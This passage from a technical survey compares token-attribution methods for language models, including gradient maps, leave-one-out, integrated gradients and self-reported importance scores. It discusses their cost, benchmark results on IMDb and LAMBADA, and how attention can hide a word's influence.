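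Several words can also count towards one label. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts by filling the gap in "Patient has diagnosis ...". "Healthy" counts towards one label, and "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count towards the other.

### Importance for the prompt's own words

A gradient map covers every token the model reads, including the instruction. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, found that the words "Sentence" and "Question" had high importance for small language models when they labeled parts of a prompt. Such scores can be faithful, because the choice of label can affect the output. In another prompt, beginning with "Passage", part of that word had a negative score for Llama-3.2-1B, and replacing the word with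 "Sentence" turned a muddled response into a coherent one.

A saliency map meant to show which words of a review mattered can leave out the instruction. For leave-one-out, this means never deleting the instruction's words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde computed scores with integrated gradients and removed the prompt's tokens from the combined results. Masking the remaining high-scoring tokens still had weak or even negative effects on the predicted probability of dementia, so removing the prompt's tokens did not make the map faithful.

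Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, try to remove the instruction's influence on the model's hidden vectors. They run the prompt without a review, record the resulting hidden vector, and subtract it from the vector of each token in the full input. This assumes that the instruction adds roughly the same vector to every token's vector, whatever the review contains.

### The cost of one run per word

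Leave-one-out on a text of $n$ tokens processes $n^2$ tokens in total, not counting the prompt.

| Text | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 20-word sentence, one token per word | 21 | 400 |
| 2,000-token review, one token at a time | 2,001 | 4,000,000 |
| The same review, one 20-token sentence at a time | 101 | 200,000 |

Leave-one-out takes 10,000 times as much processing for the review as for the sentence, although the review is only 100 times as long. A run needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so scoring every token of the review with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Hardware that performs $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about half an hour, compared with about one second for a single run on the full review. A gradient map requires access to the weights but takes only that single run plus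 a backward pass.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the cost of leave-one-out for passages that a model reads before answering a question. Their score is the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability when one passage is missing. For a single-token answer, this ranks the passages of one text in the same order as the fall in probability. They combine several shortcuts:

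- **Reusing earlier computation.** In a model that reads from left to right, deleting a passage does not affect the vectors of the tokens before it. Storing these vectors saves about half the work and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. BERT cannot use this shortcut because its vectors also depend on later words.
- **Removing large pieces first.** The method scores whole paragraphs, keeps the best ones, and scores sentences only within those.
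- **Using a smaller model.** A model from the same family estimates how probable the large model's answer is with each passage missing. It can supply the final scores or only select passages for the large model to score.

Suppose the 2,000-token review has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Scoring the paragraphs, and then the sentences in the two highest-scoring ones, takes about 28,000 tokens instead of 200,000. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one would cut the compute per token by a factor of almost nine.

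Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, and the results stayed closer to the exact scores than those of other methods. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. When a small model discarded half the passages, the remaining half contained 90% of the important ones.

These figures measure agreement with exact leave-one-out, so the approximation shares the exact method's faults. The shortcuts may also work less well on film reviews than on questions whose answers depend on a few passages. If two paragraphs praise a film, removing either one may barely change the model's output, and the method could discard both before it scores their sentences.

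### Near-random gradients on IMDb

The gradient baselines did poorly on sentiment when Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested them on 1,000 IMDb reviews of 200 to 500 characters, half of them positive. Their own method takes the label token's vector from the model's output layer and passes it backwards through a simplified version of the network.

The test has two parts, both using the probability of the correct label token. "Disruption" replaces the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, and "recovery" replaces all the others. Each result is an area under a curve, and the total is recovery minus disruption. The scores seem to be percentages of the original probability. The first three columns of numbers are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

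| Method | Disruption (lower is better) | Recovery (higher is better) | Total | Total on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 | −1.18 |
| Gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 | 8.74 |
| Gradient × input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 | −18.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 | 15.89 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 | 26.32 |

On Llama-3.1, both gradient baselines did about as well as random scores. Random zeroing preserved most of the probability, which suggests the model can classify a review from many different parts of it. Jantsch and colleagues likewise attribute the weak results of other methods to sentiment being spread over many tokens. On SQuAD, where the answer usually depends on one short passage, gradient × input totaled 29.15, compared with 1.75 for random scores.

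The choice of gradient variant could also explain much of the weakness. "Gradient" can mean a norm or a signed mean, and a signed mean did badly on BERT. Gradient × input had a total of −18.54 on Llama-2, meaning that removing its top tokens did less damage than removing random ones. The ranking therefore contained information but was partly reversed, which would fit scores of the right size with the wrong sign.

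On a dataset of factual statements, Jantsch and colleagues compared the sum of each method's scores with the logit that the scores should explain. Gradient × input had a normalised error of 1.01, close to the error of 1 that scores adding up to zero would give. Llama models normalise their vectors in every layer, so positive and negative scores probably cancel as they do in BERT.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing tokens to form the reference input may create out-of-distribution inputs. They zeroed only tokens in the review and left the instruction intact, which limits this problem. They did not include leave-one-out among the methods for scoring input tokens.

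### A strong gradient norm on one-word answers

The gradient norm did much better in *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026). *Jacobian Scopes* tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of either a story passage (the LAMBADA dataset) or a translation from German. Both tasks call for a one-word answer, as prompted classification does, though neither is classification.

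They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct token, so a more negative score is better. One of their three methods, Semantic Scope, is the ordinary gradient norm of the correct token's logit. The other two, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, measure how sensitive the whole output distribution or its sharpness is to each token. Their gradient × input baseline takes the length of the component-by-component product, so it has no sign either. These are the results on LAMBADA for the larger models, with zero vectors and then padding tokens as the reference input:

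| Model and reference input | Random | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Best of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, zero | −0.23 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, zero | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Gemma-3 4B, zero | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, padding | −0.34 | −1.32 | −1.35 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, padding | −0.54 | −1.81 | −1.73 | −2.24 |
| Gemma-3 4B, padding | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.54 |

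With zero vectors, one of the new methods significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations. But on LLaMA and Gemma, the gradient norm already achieved nearly all of the improvement over random scores.

Jantsch and colleagues also used zero vectors, so the reference input alone cannot explain why their gradients did so much worse. The remaining differences include the gradient variant, the task and the number of tokens replaced. Testing both signed and unsigned gradients on the same IMDb reviews would help separate their effects.

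The reference input still affects a method's measured performance. On Gemma-3 4B, the gradient norm beat random scores by 1.49 with zero vectors as the reference but by only 0.26 with padding tokens, although its importance scores were the same in both cases.

### Two benchmarks that are harder to interpret

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) combine second derivatives, attention, and a form of leave-one-out that measures how the output distribution changes when one token is masked. They tested HETA with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which perturb the input according to the importance scores and measure how far the output shifts. With Llama-3.1-70B on LongRA, a dataset of related word pairs such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" separated by distracting sentences, HETA had a Soft-NC score of 9.9. Integrated gradients, the only gradient baseline in the main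 comparison, scored 0.13.

The comparison included neither the plain gradient nor leave-one-out, so it is not evidence against them. The result for integrated gradients is doubtful. Its Soft-NC score on Llama-3.1-70B was 0.13 on all three datasets, and three other baselines also had identical scores on each dataset, which would be surprising for separate measurements. The reference input may also have weakened integrated gradients. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues found that a path starting at zero passes through inputs on which language models give undue attention to certain tokens.

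Pramanik and colleagues also tested short answers. They joined a story to a science passage, asked a question about the science, and subtracted the importance of the story's tokens from the importance of the science passage's tokens. On Llama, HETA scored 5.10 and integrated gradients scored −0.28. HETA's scores cannot be negative, and Pramanik and colleagues define the measure so that these scores add up to 1. The difference should therefore never exceed 1, so the reported values must be on some other scale.

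Shilpika and colleagues did compare both baselines with a new method. It averages over likely replacements for a token, as Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt did, but takes their likelihoods from the model that it explains. A left-to-right model predicts a token only from the words before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to include the words after it. The weight of a candidate $v$ is

$$B(v) \propto P(v \mid \text{words before}) \; P(\text{words after} \mid \text{words before}, v)$$

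The importance score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the original token to its weighted average probability over all candidates. A token with weight $q$ can score at most $-\ln q$, so predictable tokens cannot score highly, as with the earlier replacement methods.

The new method did better than the others, or nearly as well, in most cases across six small models. Shilpika and colleagues show these results only as charts, and seven prompts are too few to rank the methods reliably. Their gradient × input baseline multiplies the gradient and input component by component, so its performance may depend on how the software reduces the products to one score. Their deletion test replaces tokens, which favours the new method because it also works by replacement. The new method requires an extreme amount of computation because it tries the entire vocabulary at each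 position. With GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires about a million runs.

### When the model writes down its confidence

A language model can also state how important each word was. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's statements with occlusion and LIME on film reviews. They asked for a number between −1 and 1 for every word, or only for the most important words. ChatGPT gave its explanation before its prediction in some runs and after it in others.

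Gradients could not be calculated for ChatGPT because the model was closed. ChatGPT was prompted to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. It output 1.000 for one positive review and 0.8 for another.

A confidence that the model writes out as a number is too coarse for leave-one-out. In the toy sentence "a terribly charming film", deleting "terribly" lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.953. Both round to 1.0 at one decimal place, so the word gets a score of zero. Rounding can also magnify a difference, since a fall from 0.951 to 0.949 becomes a fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

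The model generates the written number digit by digit, and Huang and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the number is not simply a rounded softmax confidence. The probability of writing "8" could rise from 0.55 to 0.95 after a deletion, and the answer would still be 0.8. If a provider returns token probabilities, using those of the label tokens avoids this problem.

The importance scores ChatGPT gave to words did about as well as occlusion and LIME on tests of faithfulness, but often disagreed with them about which words mattered. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's scores were faithful, because very different explanations can get similar results if most deletions leave the confidence ChatGPT states unchanged. Huang and colleagues conclude that the usual tests may be unsuitable for such models. ChatGPT's scores also can't be compared directly with leave-one-out scores when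 a review is classified as negative, because ChatGPT gave positive numbers to favourable words, whereas leave-one-out gives them to words that support the prediction.

More recently, Joshi and colleagues graded explanations of versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral that they had trained as classifiers. They compared maps for these models with GPT-4.1's rankings of the words that justified each label. On positive reviews, GPT-4.1's agreement with human rankings was 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical, almost the same as the 0.72 between two people. On negative reviews, the figures were 0.60 and 0.64. GPT-4.1's rankings are a reasonable substitute for human judgement, but they measure only how plausible an explanation is, because GPT-4.1 had no access to how the other models reached their predictions.

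### Saturation and self-repair inside transformers

Pramanik and colleagues added second derivatives to HETA to deal with saturation, but as in the toy model, these recover only part of a large change. Their example is the function $f(u) = \ln(1 + e^u)$, which is almost flat when $u$ is very negative. Raising $u$ from −8 to 0 increases the function by 0.693, but an estimate from the first and second derivatives gives only 0.013.

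Attention can also hide a word's influence. An attention layer gives each token a raw score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors. When one token loses weight, the others gain it. If another token has a similar value vector, the average hardly changes, which is a form of self-repair.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that this can make the gradient of an attention score nearly zero even if the output depends strongly on the corresponding weight. Let $a_j$ be the raw score of token $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output logit $z$ with respect to that weight. The chain rule gives

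$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k \Big)$$

Suppose "charming" and "delightful" each have a weight of 0.49 and $g = 4$, while the remaining words share a weight of 0.02 and have $g = 0$. The logit is 3.92, but its gradient with respect to the attention score of "charming" is only 0.49 × (4 − 3.92), or about 0.04. Deleting "charming" shifts most of its weight to "delightful" and lowers the logit by 0.08, while deleting both words lowers it by 3.92.

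Leave-one-out would therefore underrate both words, even when it measures the change in the logit. Gradient × input may do better because a word's embedding also affects its value vector. If the value vector is proportional to the embedding, the gradient through the value vector gives each word a score of 0.49 × 4 = 1.96. The proof concerns attention scores inside the network, so it does not imply that the gradient with respect to the whole embedding vanishes.

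Jantsch and colleagues' results on IMDb fit this distinction. Their method uses the same softmax derivative but can weight the two routes through attention differently. The total was 6.78 with only the attention scores, 28.37 with only the value vectors, and 38.26 with both weighted equally, so the attention scores still added useful information.
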